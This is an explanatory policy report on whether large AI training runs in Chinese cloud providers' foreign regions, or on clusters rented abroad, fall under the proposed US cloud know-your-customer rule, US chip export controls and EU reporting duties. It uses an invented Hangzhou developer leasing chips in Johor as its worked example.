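# Chinese cloud providers' data centers abroad and the reach of US know-your-customer rules

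## Cloud regions, AI chips and the five questions to ask about a training run

Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and Tencent Cloud, which belong to three large Chinese technology companies, rent computing power to customers in China and abroad. Their foreign data centers are in Southeast Asia, the Middle East, Europe and Latin America. Training an AI model takes a great deal of computing power for a few weeks or months, and many developers rent it because building their own data center would cost too much. A developer can therefore train a large model in Malaysia on machines rented from a Chinese company, and a Chinese developer can rent machines there from other providers.

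It is hard to say whether any Western government must be told about such a run. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify who their foreign customers are, a check known in banking as "know your customer" (KYC), and to report some of the AI training those customers do. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI policy documents, lists the proposal as not yet enacted. US export controls on AI chips are in force and cover some of the same activity, and the European Union has rules for developers. Because these measures apply to different things (the seller, the chip and the model, respectively), there is no single answer to whether a run is regulated.

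### What a cloud provider sells, and from where

Infrastructure as a service (IaaS) lets customers rent servers, processors, storage and networking over the internet and choose what to run on them. Much of the cloud is instead finished software, such as webmail, whose customers never deal with the machine. *The NIST Definition of Cloud Computing* (Mell and Grance, 2011), published by the US standards agency, defines IaaS by what the customer controls, which includes the operating system and the programs but not the underlying hardware. A developer training a model wants this control because it has its own training code to run.

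The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, also drafted the 2024 proposal. BIS's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) defines IaaS to include "dedicated" products, in which one customer gets the whole physical machine, so leasing a whole machine does not by itself take a deal outside the American definition.

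Some training involves no rental. Alibaba develops AI models as well as renting out machines, and if it trains a model on its own chips in its own data center, there is no outside customer to identify. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) suggested leaving room for a KYC scheme to also cover in-house computing above some threshold.

A cloud region is a named location, of one or more data centers, from which a provider sells services under its own brand. Alibaba Cloud's *Regions and zones*, a page of its customer documentation, names regions after cities and divides them into zones, each with its own power and networking. The customer picks a region when buying a service and cannot change it afterward. Johor, in southern Malaysia next to Singapore, has two zones, and Kuala Lumpur has three.

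Anyone can look up Alibaba Cloud's list of regions, but an entry for Johor does not show whether the buildings hold ten thousand AI chips or none, and the company warns that some products are unavailable in some regions. It is also not always clear who runs a region. The list marks Riyadh as a "Partner Region", which suggests that another company is involved.

A rented cluster is a group of AI chips in a data center that another firm owns or operates, leased (often whole) to one customer. In Mell and Grance's terms, a cloud region is a public cloud, open to anybody, and a rented cluster is closer to a private cloud, which serves one organization but may belong to a third party. A rented cluster doesn't need a brand or an entry on a public list of regions. Chinese companies tend to be the sellers in cloud regions and the buyers of rented clusters, and several of the rules depend on which role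 they have. For example, Alibaba Cloud is the seller in its Johor region, while a Chinese developer that leases a cluster from a Malaysian operator is the buyer.

### Why large runs need thousands of linked chips

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Multiplying 2.5 by 1.2 is one FLOP. Training a model consists of an enormous number of such multiplications and additions, and the size of a training run is their total. A common rule of thumb allows six FLOP for every parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text. A model with 100 billion parameters, trained on 17 trillion tokens, then takes

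6 × 10^11 × 1.7 × 10^13 ≈ 10^25 FLOP.

Here, "large training run" means a run of at least 10^25 FLOP, the level at which EU law presumes that a model carries systemic risk.

Nvidia's H100, a data-center chip from 2022, can do roughly 1,000 trillion operations a second. No training run keeps its chips fully busy, so this estimate assumes 40% of that speed, or 4 × 10^14 operations a second. At that rate, 10^25 operations would take one chip 2.5 × 10^10 seconds, or about 790 years, and would take 10,000 chips 29 days. Data centers for advanced models already held tens of thousands of AI chips when *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) examined what governments could ask of the companies that run them.

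The chips also need a very fast network. They divide the work and must combine their results at each small step before the next can start, so a slow connection leaves expensive hardware idle. The developer therefore needs a block of chips together, usually in one place, rather than ten thousand scattered among ordinary customers' machines.

This makes a large run hard to hide from whoever operates the machines. Heim and colleagues argue that billing records and basic technical data, which providers already have, are probably enough to distinguish large-scale training from other uses and to measure how much computing it used. A provider would need access to the customer's code and data to confirm what data went into the model or which safety tests the developer ran. A developer might also disguise its workload, and Heim and colleagues list robustness against evasion among the unsolved problems.

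US export controls measure a chip's power in a different unit, total processing performance (TPP), which is its operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. If the chip above reaches 1,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, its TPP is 1,000 × 16 = 16,000. Many chips run twice as fast on numbers half as long, and multiplying by the bit length keeps that from doubling their TPP. According to PolicyRisk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached*, BIS has been willing since January 2026 to consider individual applications to sell China chips below 21,000 TPP.

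TPP measures how fast hardware can run, and FLOP measures how much computation someone has done with it. The US remote-access rule, in force since 19 November 2026, sets a threshold of 12,000,000 TPP for the computing that a data center supplies to certain customers. That equals 750 of the chips in the example, which would need a little over a year at 40% of full speed to reach 10^25 FLOP. A developer in a hurry would therefore choose a cluster well above the threshold for a large training run, but a cluster above the threshold may be doing something other than training.

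### Identifying, licensing and reporting

US officials have given several reasons for wanting to see who uses this much computing, and the reasons do not all concern the same people. In its 2024 proposal, BIS was worried about hackers who rent American servers, abandon them and move to new ones, sometimes through foreign resellers that may keep no record of their identities. It was also worried that these hackers might now train large models to automate their attacks. The chip controls have a military purpose, which BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) describes as restricting technology that China could use to modernize its armed forces. When it announced the remote-access rule, BIS (2026) said it aimed to stop companies from getting around the chip controls by using computing in third countries.

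Heim and colleagues make a safety argument that applies equally to American developers. The most advanced models may have dangerous capabilities. Governments often depend on what developers choose to disclose, and developers have growing incentives to obscure information. Few customers buy computing on this scale, so monitoring cloud providers would burden relatively few people.

Heim and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme depends on many countries adopting it, since AI work could otherwise move to places with weaker oversight. According to BIS's summary, some commenters on an earlier US notice, issued in 2021, said that the threat of measures to cut off suspect accounts could drive foreign customers to cloud companies headquartered outside the United States. Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent are three such companies.

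Governments have three rather different tools here, and discussions of "KYC for AI" tend to run them together.

The seller has to find out who is behind an account and keep a record. Under the 2024 proposal, that record would have to include at least the customer's name, address, source of payment and the IP addresses they log in from, none of which shows what the customer is running.

US export licensing applies to the chip. A supplier must have government permission before sending the chip to a particular place, buyer or use. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirms that sales to a company with a Chinese ultimate parent need a license even if the company itself is outside China (the headquarters rule).

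According to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS took the position in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing over a network falls outside its export rules. The remote-access rule narrows that exclusion but does not abolish it. The license still covers chips, but a supplier now needs one if it knows that the chips will serve a data center supplying large amounts of computing to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, another country under a US arms embargo, or Macau.

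Reporting means telling a public authority that someone is training or has trained a large model. Depending on the rule, either the developer or the company that supplies the computing may have to report. The 2024 proposal would require American sellers to do both identification and reporting, but identification would cover far more customers. A seller would have to verify the identity of a foreign student who rents one small server for a website, but would have to file a report only when a customer is training a large model with capabilities useful for cyberattacks.

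An export license can include a know-your-customer (KYC) requirement. A January rule in the Federal Register (2026) makes some chip exports to China conditional on the recipient running its own strict KYC checks, to keep unauthorized users from accessing the chips remotely. These checks identify users but do not amount to reports on their models.

### Five questions, and a run in Johor

For any particular run, five questions cover the ground. They start from the rental contract and work outward.

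1. Is the seller of the computing a US person (roughly, an American citizen or resident, or a company organized under American law)? The 2024 proposal would bind such sellers directly, and foreign resellers of their services through them.
2. Whose facility and chips are these? The name on the contract may belong to a company that owns neither, and the license question depends on who does.
3. Did the chips need a US license? This depends on the type of chip, where and when it moved, who controls the buyer, and what the supplier knew about its use.
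4. Does the developer or the model owe a report to anyone? Here the size of the run matters, and so does the market in which the developer offers the model.
5. What does the host state or Beijing require? A run on Malaysian soil is subject to Malaysian law whatever Washington does, and a Chinese company abroad still has a government at home.

A "no" to one of them does not end the inquiry. Suppose that Lantern, an invented AI developer with its headquarters in Hangzhou, leases 8,000 Nvidia chips for two months from Selat, an equally invented Malaysian operator with a data center in Johor. Each chip has a TPP of 16,000. Lantern plans a run of 10^25 FLOP, which at 40% of full speed takes about 36 days. (The setting is realistic enough. Malaysia is one of four Southeast Asian countries in which, according to CNA's *Why is the US targeting Southeast Asia* (2026), Washington is trying to close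 a loophole that Chinese firms have used.)

The customer-identification proposal would not cover this deal even if it became law, because Selat is not a US person and does not resell an American company's computing. Selat owns the building and the chips, so this is a rented cluster, and it does not appear on Alibaba's, Huawei's or Tencent's lists of regions.

The answer is different for the chips, which together come to 128 million TPP, more than ten times the threshold in the remote-access rule. A supplier that ships them to Johor now, knowing what Selat will do with them, needs a license. It would probably need one even without that knowledge. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), another law firm's alert, explains that the same rule added a general license requirement for advanced chips going to Malaysia. The question is more complicated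 for chips that arrived two years ago. In either case, the requirement concerns hardware and does not by itself oblige anyone to tell the US government when Lantern starts training or what it is training.

Lantern would still have to notify the European Commission of a run this size if it offers the finished model in the EU, but not if it sells only in China and Malaysia. One would have to look up Malaysia's requirements for Selat and Beijing's requirements for Lantern separately, because none of the earlier answers helps determine them.

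If Selat had an American parent company and nothing else changed, the general license requirement for Malaysia might no longer apply. Morrison Foerster describes an exclusion for qualifying buyers with a US parent, provided the exporter reports the transaction. The remote-access requirement would still apply because Lantern would still be a Chinese company. The customer-identification proposal would still not apply to Selat as the seller, because BIS proposed to exclude American providers' foreign subsidiaries from its definition.

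## Is the seller bound by the US customer-identification proposal?

Selat, the invented operator in Johor, falls outside the customer-identification proposal because it is not an American company. American companies currently do not have to identify foreign customers or report training runs under the proposal either, because BIS, which published it on 29 January 2024, has not made it a final rule.

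BIS could still finalize the proposal, and its wording would then determine which sellers have to comply. Those sellers would include some Chinese companies but not all American-owned ones.

### Two executive orders

The proposal grew out of a national emergency over foreign cyberattacks, which President Obama declared in April 2015 under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA). That law lets a president restrict dealings with foreigners during such an emergency. On 19 January 2021, President Trump signed Executive Order 13984, which deals with foreign hackers' use of American IaaS. He directed the Commerce Department to propose rules that would make American IaaS providers verify their foreign customers. The order did not itself place this duty on the providers.

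The department was slow to propose the rules. Chemical Facility Security News, a blog that follows American rulemaking, calculated that the deadline was 18 July 2021. That September, the Department of Commerce (2021) published only a preliminary notice, in which it asked the public how to carry out the order. It received 21 comments. The department sent a draft to the White House for review in August 2023, and the White House cleared it in January 2024.

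The AI provisions came late in the drafting. Chemical Facility Security News quotes the official description of the draft from the government's fall 2023 agenda, which mentions only Order 13984. On 30 October 2023, while the White House was still reviewing the draft, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on AI. According to BIS, that order called for adding reports on foreign customers who train certain large models and identity checks by foreign resellers. The customer checks and the training reports therefore rest on different orders, only one of which is still in force.

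### What an American seller would have to do

The proposed regulation (Federal Register, 2024) would require each American provider to write and follow a "customer identification program". The provider would collect the customer's name, address, email address, telephone number, source of payment and IP addresses, and the place from which the customer will use the service. It would also have to identify the customer's beneficial owners, meaning any individual who has substantial control over the customer or owns at least 25% of it. If five people owned a company equally, none would reach 25%, so the provider would have to find out whether any of them had substantial control.

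The provider would have to verify all this before opening the account. It could choose its own method, with or without documents, as long as it could form "a reasonable belief that it knows the true identity" of each customer. BIS left out national identity numbers because it thought verifying them would be too burdensome. Each program would also need rules for failed checks, including when to refuse an account and when to close one. The provider would keep its records for two years after the account closed or the customer last used it.

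The proposal does not cover an account if the customer and all its beneficial owners are American, but the provider still has to ask every customer some questions to establish that. A Delaware company with a 30% Chinese owner would still be covered, so a foreign developer could not avoid the rules just by setting up an American shell company.

Some commenters on the 2021 notice thought customer identification would fail because skilled hackers know how to get around identity checks. That objection is serious when a hacker needs one cheap server for a week, but weaker for a large training run, where the customer signs a contract worth millions of dollars. Such a customer would have trouble hiding that it exists, although it might still hide who owns it.

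Under the identification program, a provider would keep its foreign customers' names and give them to the government only when investigators asked. Each year, it would send the Commerce Department a certification describing how it checks identities and detects large training runs. The certification would also give the number of the provider's customers, details of any foreign accounts it had failed to verify, and a list of all its foreign resellers. The reseller list would give the government new information. BIS wrote that it could not estimate how many foreign resellers there are, because only the providers know.

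A foreign reseller would need its own identification program, and the American provider would have to make sure it had one. If the Commerce Department asked for a copy of the reseller's program, the provider would have ten days to hand it over. If the provider knew that a reseller had not fixed problems the provider had found, it would have 30 days to end the relationship.

Providers could apply for an exemption from the identification program by showing that they had good security practices against abuse, but no exemption would cover the training report.

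BIS estimated that the rule would affect between 25 and 1,837 firms. The low figure covers the main American providers, and the high one adds every telecommunications reseller in the country, most of which probably do not resell IaaS. The maximum civil penalty would be $250,000 (before adjustment for inflation) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, so a $20 million lease could bring a penalty of up to $40 million. Willful violations could bring a fine of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison.

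### The training report

A provider would have to report any deal with a foreign person that "results or could result in the training of a large AI model" with capabilities useful for cyberattacks. The regulation lists many such capabilities, including finding software vulnerabilities and spreading disinformation. A capable general-purpose model could do several of these things, so a provider could not tell from the list alone which deals to report.

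BIS planned to publish the technical conditions for reporting a training run later and update them as the technology changed. It mentioned the amount of computation used in training as one possible condition but proposed no number. Order 14110 set an interim threshold of 10^26 operations, ten times the size of a large training run as defined here. If BIS had adopted that threshold, Lantern's run of 10^25 FLOP would have fallen below it, and even an American seller would not have had to report the run.

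The duty would depend on what the provider knows. BIS proposed to define "knowledge" broadly, much as its export rules do. A provider would count as knowing something if it was aware that it was highly probable, or if it deliberately avoided the facts. So a seller that leases 8,000 linked chips to an AI developer could not protect itself by asking no questions.

The regulation gives four examples, two of which are less obvious than a plain rental. In one, an American company must report when it invests in a foreign developer and pays partly in computing credits, which the developer is likely to spend on training a model of the relevant kind. In the other, an American company must report when it trains a model for a foreign customer on equipment in somebody else's building. The example gives the building's owner no duty.

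The report would identify the customer and its ultimate owner in much the same detail as the identification program. About the training run itself, it would state:

- the estimated number of operations
- the expected start and completion dates
- the training practices, including the model of AI chip
- how the developer stores and protects the trained model's weights (the numbers that make up the model)
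- any security incidents in the past four years that exposed weights or source code.

A provider could take the dates and the type of chip from its own contract, but it would have to ask the customer how the weights are protected. The list doesn't include the training data or safety test results, although BIS could ask for more information after reading a report, and the provider would have 15 days to answer.

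The provider would have to file its first report within 15 days of the transaction, or of learning about it. If the sale went through a foreign reseller, the reseller would have 15 days to tell the American provider, which would have to pass the report on to the department within 30 days of the transaction.

Suppose Lantern rented its chips from an American company instead of Selat, and BIS had set a threshold low enough to cover the run. If the contract made the purpose clear, the provider's 15 days to report would start with the deal, and the report might arrive before training began. If the provider didn't realize what Lantern was doing until day 10 of the 36-day run, the report could arrive as late as day 25. In both cases Lantern could continue, because the regulation requires notice but not permission.

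### Barring a person or a country

The proposal would let the Secretary of Commerce order American providers to refuse accounts, or attach conditions to them, under two "special measures". One covers particular foreign persons who have a pattern of using American IaaS for cyberattacks, or of selling it to people who do. The other covers whole foreign jurisdictions where a significant number of people do either.

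To impose either measure, the Secretary would need reasonable grounds to conclude that someone was using American IaaS for malicious cyber activity. Training a large model would not be enough. The Secretary would also have to consult the State, Treasury, Defense, Justice and Homeland Security departments and the Director of National Intelligence, and consider whether the measure would put American providers at a significant competitive disadvantage.

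A measure could last 365 days unless the Secretary extended it, and providers would not have to act on it for the first 180. Without an extension it would therefore bind them for about six months. (BIS's introduction to the proposal gives a different delay, of 30 days after publication, and BIS would have to settle on one of these before finalizing the rule.)

The measures restrict accounts with American providers and their resellers. If the Secretary barred all customers in China, a developer in Hangzhou would lose its account with an American cloud company but could still rent Alibaba's own machines in Singapore.

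### Which sellers the definitions cover

BIS defines a US IaaS provider as "any United States person that offers any Infrastructure as a Service product", so coverage depends almost entirely on who counts as a US person. The term covers citizens, permanent residents, any "entity organized under the laws of the United States" or of a state ("including foreign branches"), and "any person located in the United States". A foreign reseller is "a foreign person who has established an Infrastructure as a Service Account" to provide IaaS products to a third party.

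Applied to the sellers that matter here, the definitions give these results:

| Seller | US person? | Duties if BIS finalized the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba Cloud, selling its own machines in Singapore | No | None |
| A Chinese provider's Delaware subsidiary, selling from a region in the US | Yes | Full duties |
| A Chinese provider abroad, reselling an American provider's computing | No | Duties through its American supplier, for that computing only |
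| An American provider's branch in Singapore | Yes | Full duties |
| An American provider's Singapore subsidiary, selling its own machines | No | None |

The result for Alibaba Cloud's Singapore region depends on the seller being a company organized outside the United States. Using American chips there would not change the result, because the definitions do not refer to where hardware comes from. Serving American customers would not bring the region under the proposed rules either.

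Chinese ownership does not exempt a seller. A Delaware company is a US person whoever its shareholders are, so a Chinese provider's American subsidiary would have the same duties as any American rival. The case is a little less clear if the Chinese parent sells from a data center in Virginia without an American subsidiary. The service would certainly be a US product, since BIS's definition includes anything operated on American territory. The parent could argue that it is not itself "located in the United States", but that would be hard to defend if it had machines and staff there.

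The identification duties apply to American providers "of U.S. IaaS products", meaning products owned by a US person or operated in the United States. The section on training reports refers only to "each U.S. IaaS provider". Suppose the Delaware subsidiary sells computing that its Chinese parent owns in Singapore. Read literally, the proposal would not require the subsidiary to check those customers' identities, but would require it to report them if they trained a large enough model. It isn't clear that BIS intended this.

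The foreign-reseller provisions are the only ones that would apply to a Chinese provider outside the United States. If a provider rented 2,000 chips from an American company, owned another 6,000, and sold time on all of them, it would have to identify its foreign customers, including Chinese ones, only for the 2,000 rented chips. The American supplier would enforce the requirement by threatening to end the contract. That threat would matter less to a Chinese company with plenty of its own chips than to a small reseller with none.

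The proposal would cover American companies' foreign branches but not their foreign subsidiaries. A branch is legally the same company as its head office, while a subsidiary is a separate company, usually organized under local law. An American provider could run the same kind of data center in Singapore under either arrangement, but only the branch would have duties under the proposal. Several commenters had asked BIS to exclude subsidiaries, arguing that Order 13984 was about threats from American cloud products and did not extend to products offered by foreign subsidiaries. BIS agreed to leave them out.

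How much this exclusion would matter depends on who owns the machines. If the American parent owns them and the Singapore subsidiary only sells access, one could argue that the subsidiary is a foreign reseller with an account at its own parent, and so would need an identification program despite the exclusion. That argument is much weaker if the subsidiary owns the machines, so an American-owned data center could be as far outside the proposal as Alibaba's.

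### Still a proposal in December 2026

The proposed rule is a request for comments. *Commerce Proposes Significant New Regulations on AI Training and IaaS Providers*, an alert from the law firm Steptoe, says the proposal "does not impose any immediate obligations on industry". In its announcement, the Bureau of Industry and Security was still asking for views on matters as basic as the minimum standard of verification and the meaning of key terms. Comments closed on 29 April 2024.

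No final rule followed, and there is no public sign that the proposal was formally withdrawn. The best recent evidence of the government's intentions is the Department of Commerce's *Statement of Regulatory and Deregulatory Priorities* for 2026. It lists the five sets of regulations that BIS administers, and cloud customer identification is not one of them. It also lists BIS's most important planned actions, which concern copper tariffs, drones and export controls on AI.

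According to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Trump's 2026 Unified Agenda* (2026), the White House released the annual plan in early July, together with a much longer agenda of individual rules. The department's statement covers only its priorities for the year, so the proposal's absence shows that finalizing it was not one of them, but does not show that BIS has abandoned it.

The remote-access rule of November 2026, which is easy to confuse with the proposal, did not fill the gap. It requires licenses for chips and does not regulate the sale of computing.

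The proposal has lost part of its legal basis, because an order signed on 20 January 2025 revoked Order 14110. President Trump's March 2026 notice in the Federal Register (2026) records that revocation. It also extends the 2015 emergency for another year and lists Order 13984 among the steps taken under that emergency.

The customer checks come from Order 13984, so BIS could finalize them on the same legal basis it had in 2024. The reseller provisions have a weaker basis. BIS attributed them to Order 14110, but Order 13984 also mentions verifying the identity of a "sub-lessee", which gives the department some legal support for them.

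The revocation of Order 14110 weakened the legal basis for the training report the most, because that order contained the instruction to create the report and decide which models it should cover. The revocation did not automatically remove the report from the proposal, and the regulation's formal list of legal authorities never included Order 14110. BIS might argue that IEEPA and Order 13984 are enough. Chemical Facility Security News points to a section of Order 13984 that gives the department broad power to issue rules serving that order's purposes. But those purposes concern cyberattacks through American cloud services, so a duty to report AI training would be easier to challenge in court without an order that calls for one. A new order could solve this problem.

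Dropping the training report and keeping the customer checks would be close to what Georgetown University researchers Feldgoise and Dohmen recommended in *Comment on BIS Request for Comment*. They supported the identification requirement despite its limitations, but urged BIS not to introduce AI model monitoring until it had persuaded allies to adopt matching rules.

The proposal would treat American and Chinese sellers differently, but it is not yet in force. For now, an American cloud company that rents 10,000 chips to a foreign developer has no duty under it, and neither does Alibaba Cloud. A final rule would probably not bind anyone immediately, because BIS expected to require compliance within a year of publication. Export rules may already require the American company to check the customer in some cases, and BIS believes that many providers collect much of the information for their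 own purposes. Commenters told BIS that providers normally ask for an email address and a payment method, but that there is no uniform set of data.

The customer-identification rule is only a proposal, but summaries of it can be misread as describing current law. Akin's *Commerce Department Proposes "Know Your Customer" Requirements* (2024) describes "a proposed rule requiring U.S. cloud companies" to determine whether foreigners are using American data centers to train AI models. Repeating that description without the word "proposed" would make the rule sound as if it were already in force. AGORA's summary begins "Require U.S. IaaS providers to implement Customer Identification Programs", which a reader who misses the status line could also mistake for an existing requirement. Crowell & Moring's *Who I(aa)S Your Foreign Customer?* (2024) uses safer wording, saying that the regulations "would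 introduce significant new requirements".

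## What Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent run abroad, and on which chips

The customer-identification proposal would not cover the machines that Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent own in Singapore, Bangkok or Riyadh. How much that matters for large training runs depends on what the companies have installed there, but they do not publish how many AI chips each region has.

### Where the regions are

In September 2025 Alibaba Cloud had 91 availability zones in 29 regions. By June 2026, after openings in France, Japan, Malaysia and Mexico, it counted 105 zones in 32 regions. More than half of those zones are in mainland China. Its July 2026 list has 43 zones in 17 regions elsewhere, including Hong Kong.

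Tencent Cloud has 70 zones in 25 regions, and 31 of the zones are outside mainland China. Huawei Cloud's *Global Layout* gives 103 zones in 34 regions, while the company's *A Solid Cloud Foundation* gives 101 zones, so one of the pages is probably out of date. Both Huawei totals include mainland China. In an April press release, Huawei Cloud (2026) said its Asia Pacific network has 18 zones in Hong Kong, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and the Philippines. Alibaba has 14 zones in those five places, and Tencent has 13.

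Fierce Network's *China’s cloud and AI giants build a parallel tech universe* describes Huawei's regions as mainly in Asia, the Middle East and South America, with others in Ireland, South Africa and Mexico. The numbers in this table are zones:

| Area | Alibaba Cloud | Tencent Cloud | Huawei Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong and Southeast Asia | Hong Kong 3, Singapore 4, Kuala Lumpur 3, Johor 2, Jakarta 3, Manila 2, Bangkok 2 | Hong Kong 3, Singapore 4, Bangkok 3, Jakarta 3, Johor Bahru 2 | 18 in the five places above |
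| Japan and South Korea | Tokyo 5, Seoul 2 | Tokyo 2, Osaka 1, Seoul 2 | – |
| Europe | Frankfurt 3, London 2, Paris 2 | Frankfurt 3 | Ireland |
| Middle East and Africa | Dubai 2, Riyadh 2 | Riyadh 2 | Sites include Riyadh, Egypt and South Africa |
| Americas | Silicon Valley 2, Virginia 2, Mexico 2 | Silicon Valley 2, Virginia 2, Querétaro 1, São Paulo 1 | Two regions in Mexico, others in South America |

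Some of these sites are very new. Alibaba Cloud (2026) opened its Paris region on 17 June. Tencent Cloud (2026) opened a third zone in Frankfurt in March and had also expanded in Riyadh and Osaka by June. On 18 August, Tencent Cloud (2026) announced its first Malaysian region, with up to three zones in Johor, and by November it listed two of them. Huawei planned to open a third Irish zone in early 2026, according to Techzine's *Huawei Cloud gets third Availability Zone in Ireland*.

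In September 2025, Fintech News Singapore reported that Alibaba would build eight new data centers, starting in Brazil, France and the Netherlands. Alibaba's July 2026 list includes Paris but nothing in Brazil or the Netherlands.

Some sites involve local partners. Alibaba's partner in Riyadh is the Saudi Cloud Computing Company, a joint venture that Alibaba Cloud, the Saudi telecom group stc and other investors set up in 2022. Huawei and local partners built a cloud in Malaysia, but Huawei does not count it among its five Asia Pacific regions. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), Alibaba has also secured agreements to store cloud data in Oman, though Alibaba lists no region there.

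No Gulf site came off these lists after the US-Israeli war on Iran began in February 2026. Alibaba still listed two zones each in Dubai and Riyadh in July, and Tencent expanded in Riyadh within months of the war's start. But a region can stay listed despite damage or a long outage, so this is weak evidence that the war had no effect.

The position of Chinese providers in the United Arab Emirates is also unclear. The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded from global AI* says that the UAE excluded Chinese technology in return for access to Nvidia and Microsoft products. The exclusion cannot have been complete, because Alibaba has since launched a second data center in Dubai, according to Dubai Media Office's *Alibaba Cloud launches second data center in Dubai*.

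The three companies are much smaller than their American rivals. Fierce Network cites an estimate from Synergy Research Group, a market research firm, that Alibaba had 4% of the world cloud market in July 2025 and Huawei 2%, against 30% for Amazon. Gartner, another research firm, estimated that Alibaba had 7.2% of the infrastructure-as-a-service (IaaS) market in 2024 and Huawei 4.1%. Both estimates include China, where the two companies are strongest, so their shares abroad must be lower. They do better in some countries. For example, Huawei Cloud cites a Gartner ranking that puts it third by revenue in Thailand's IaaS market.

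### What a list of regions shows about training

In Alibaba's foreign regions, a zone seems to be roughly one data center. The company has five data centers and five zones in Malaysia, and Alibaba Cloud gives the same figures for Japan. Its 43 zones outside mainland China are therefore probably about 43 data centers. Most of their floor space may hold ordinary servers for shops, games and banks.

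When Alibaba described its new sites in June 2026, it listed computing, storage, networking, security and databases, along with AI products for analyzing data, building software agents and running finished models. It didn't mention AI chips or clusters for training. Tencent's announcement for Johor likewise concentrated on products that use finished models. Both announcements are consistent with The Irish Times' *China’s tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025), which reports that Chinese companies use data centers in Southeast Asia to serve overseas customers as well as to train models.

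The best systematic evidence about chips comes from researchers at Oxford and other universities, who counted cloud regions in October 2023 and again in 2025. For the first census, reported in *Compute North vs. Compute South*, Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins checked the websites and customer interfaces of six providers (Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent). They recorded, for each region, whether a customer could rent any of five types of Nvidia chip. They found 187 regions in 39 countries, and 101 of the regions offered at least one of the five.

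The published figures are by country, but for a few countries they are enough to work out what a Chinese provider offered. The only one of the 187 regions in Malaysia was almost certainly Alibaba's in Kuala Lumpur, because none of the three American companies had opened a region there yet and Tencent's came in 2026. Its best chip was the V100, which Nvidia launched in 2017. The two regions in Mexico, almost certainly Huawei's, had nothing newer either. No region in the UAE offered any of the five chips, so Alibaba's region in Dubai had none of them.

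A V100 can do about 125 trillion 16-bit operations a second, an eighth of the H100's speed. Lantern's run of 10^25 FLOP takes 36 days on 8,000 H100-class chips and would need 64,000 V100s to finish in the same time. It is very unlikely that any of those regions had that many.

In 2025 the researchers repeated the census and added three European providers. Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, in *人工智能计算主权* ("AI compute sovereignty"), asked how much AI computing each country has on its territory, which countries' companies own the data centers, and which supply the chips. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that 132 of 225 regions had AI chips, and that those 132 were in 33 countries. In 24 of these countries, at least some of the chips were good enough for training, while the other nine had only chips for running finished models.

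American companies operated 87 of the 132 regions with AI chips, Chinese companies 39 and European companies six, according to The Decoder. China hosted only 22 of the 132, so Chinese companies must have rented out AI chips in at least 17 regions elsewhere. That number may include Hong Kong, which the 2023 census counted separately from China.

The census cannot show whether any of these regions could handle a large run, because it records which types of chip a region has but not how many. A region with one server of eight H100s looks the same as a region with 10,000 linked H100s. The eight chips would need about a century for Lantern's run. The OECD's *The geography of AI compute*, which uses the same method, names this as its main limitation.

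Lehdonvirta and colleagues interviewed ten experts, including three from large cloud providers, but none could or would say how many chips each region has. The experts agreed that the numbers vary a great deal, and that some regions have so few chips that only a handful of customers can use them or only small models are practical. The researchers concluded that counting chips would probably make the concentration in the United States look even stronger.

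The census could also understate what is there, because it left out non-Nvidia chips in 2023 and excludes private clusters. One of the experts thought any smuggled chips in China were probably in private clusters, because a public cloud that openly broke the rules would endanger its business with Nvidia.

Since November 2023, the headquarters rule has required suppliers to have a license to sell new Nvidia chips to any of the three companies, which is another reason to expect few such chips in these regions. Chinese developers who want them abroad have mostly rented them from other operators. Huawei can instead use its own chips.

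### What Huawei's Ascend chips can do

Huawei sells its AI chips under the name Ascend. It can install them in its own data centers without buying anything from an American chip company. (The US government opposes their use abroad, and whether its rules apply to them is a question about chip licensing.)

The 910C was Huawei's best chip in 2025. The 950 family followed in 2026, starting with the 950PR, which went on sale in China in March. The more powerful 950DT came later. According to Huawei's September 2025 roadmap, the 910C can do 800 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, and the 950 chips can do 1,000 trillion on 8-bit numbers. If the 950 is half as fast on numbers twice as long, as most chips are, it can do about 500 trillion at 16 bits.

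This table shows how many chips Lantern would need to finish its run in 36 days, if each chip reached 40% of its full speed:

| Chip | Trillion operations a second | Chips needed |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia V100 | 125 (16-bit) | 64,000 |
| Nvidia H100 | 1,000 (16-bit) | 8,000 |
| Ascend 910C | 800 (16-bit) | 10,000 |
| Ascend 950, training at 8 bits | 1,000 (8-bit) | 8,000 |
| Ascend 950, training at 16 bits | about 500 (16-bit) | 16,000 |

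The 40% may be too high for Ascend, since developers have written most training software for Nvidia's chips. Training at 8 bits is also harder to get right than training at 16. Still, the numbers are within a factor of two of the H100's. Nvidia's newest chips are considerably faster.

Huawei makes up for weaker chips by linking more of them into a "supernode", its term for a group of chips wired to work as one machine. Forrester's *Huawei Connect 2025* rates its CloudMatrix system, which has 384 of the 910C chips, as comparable in computing power to Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, which has 72 chips. Huawei therefore uses more than five times as many chips, and correspondingly more electricity, for a similar result. Lantern would need 26 CloudMatrix systems.

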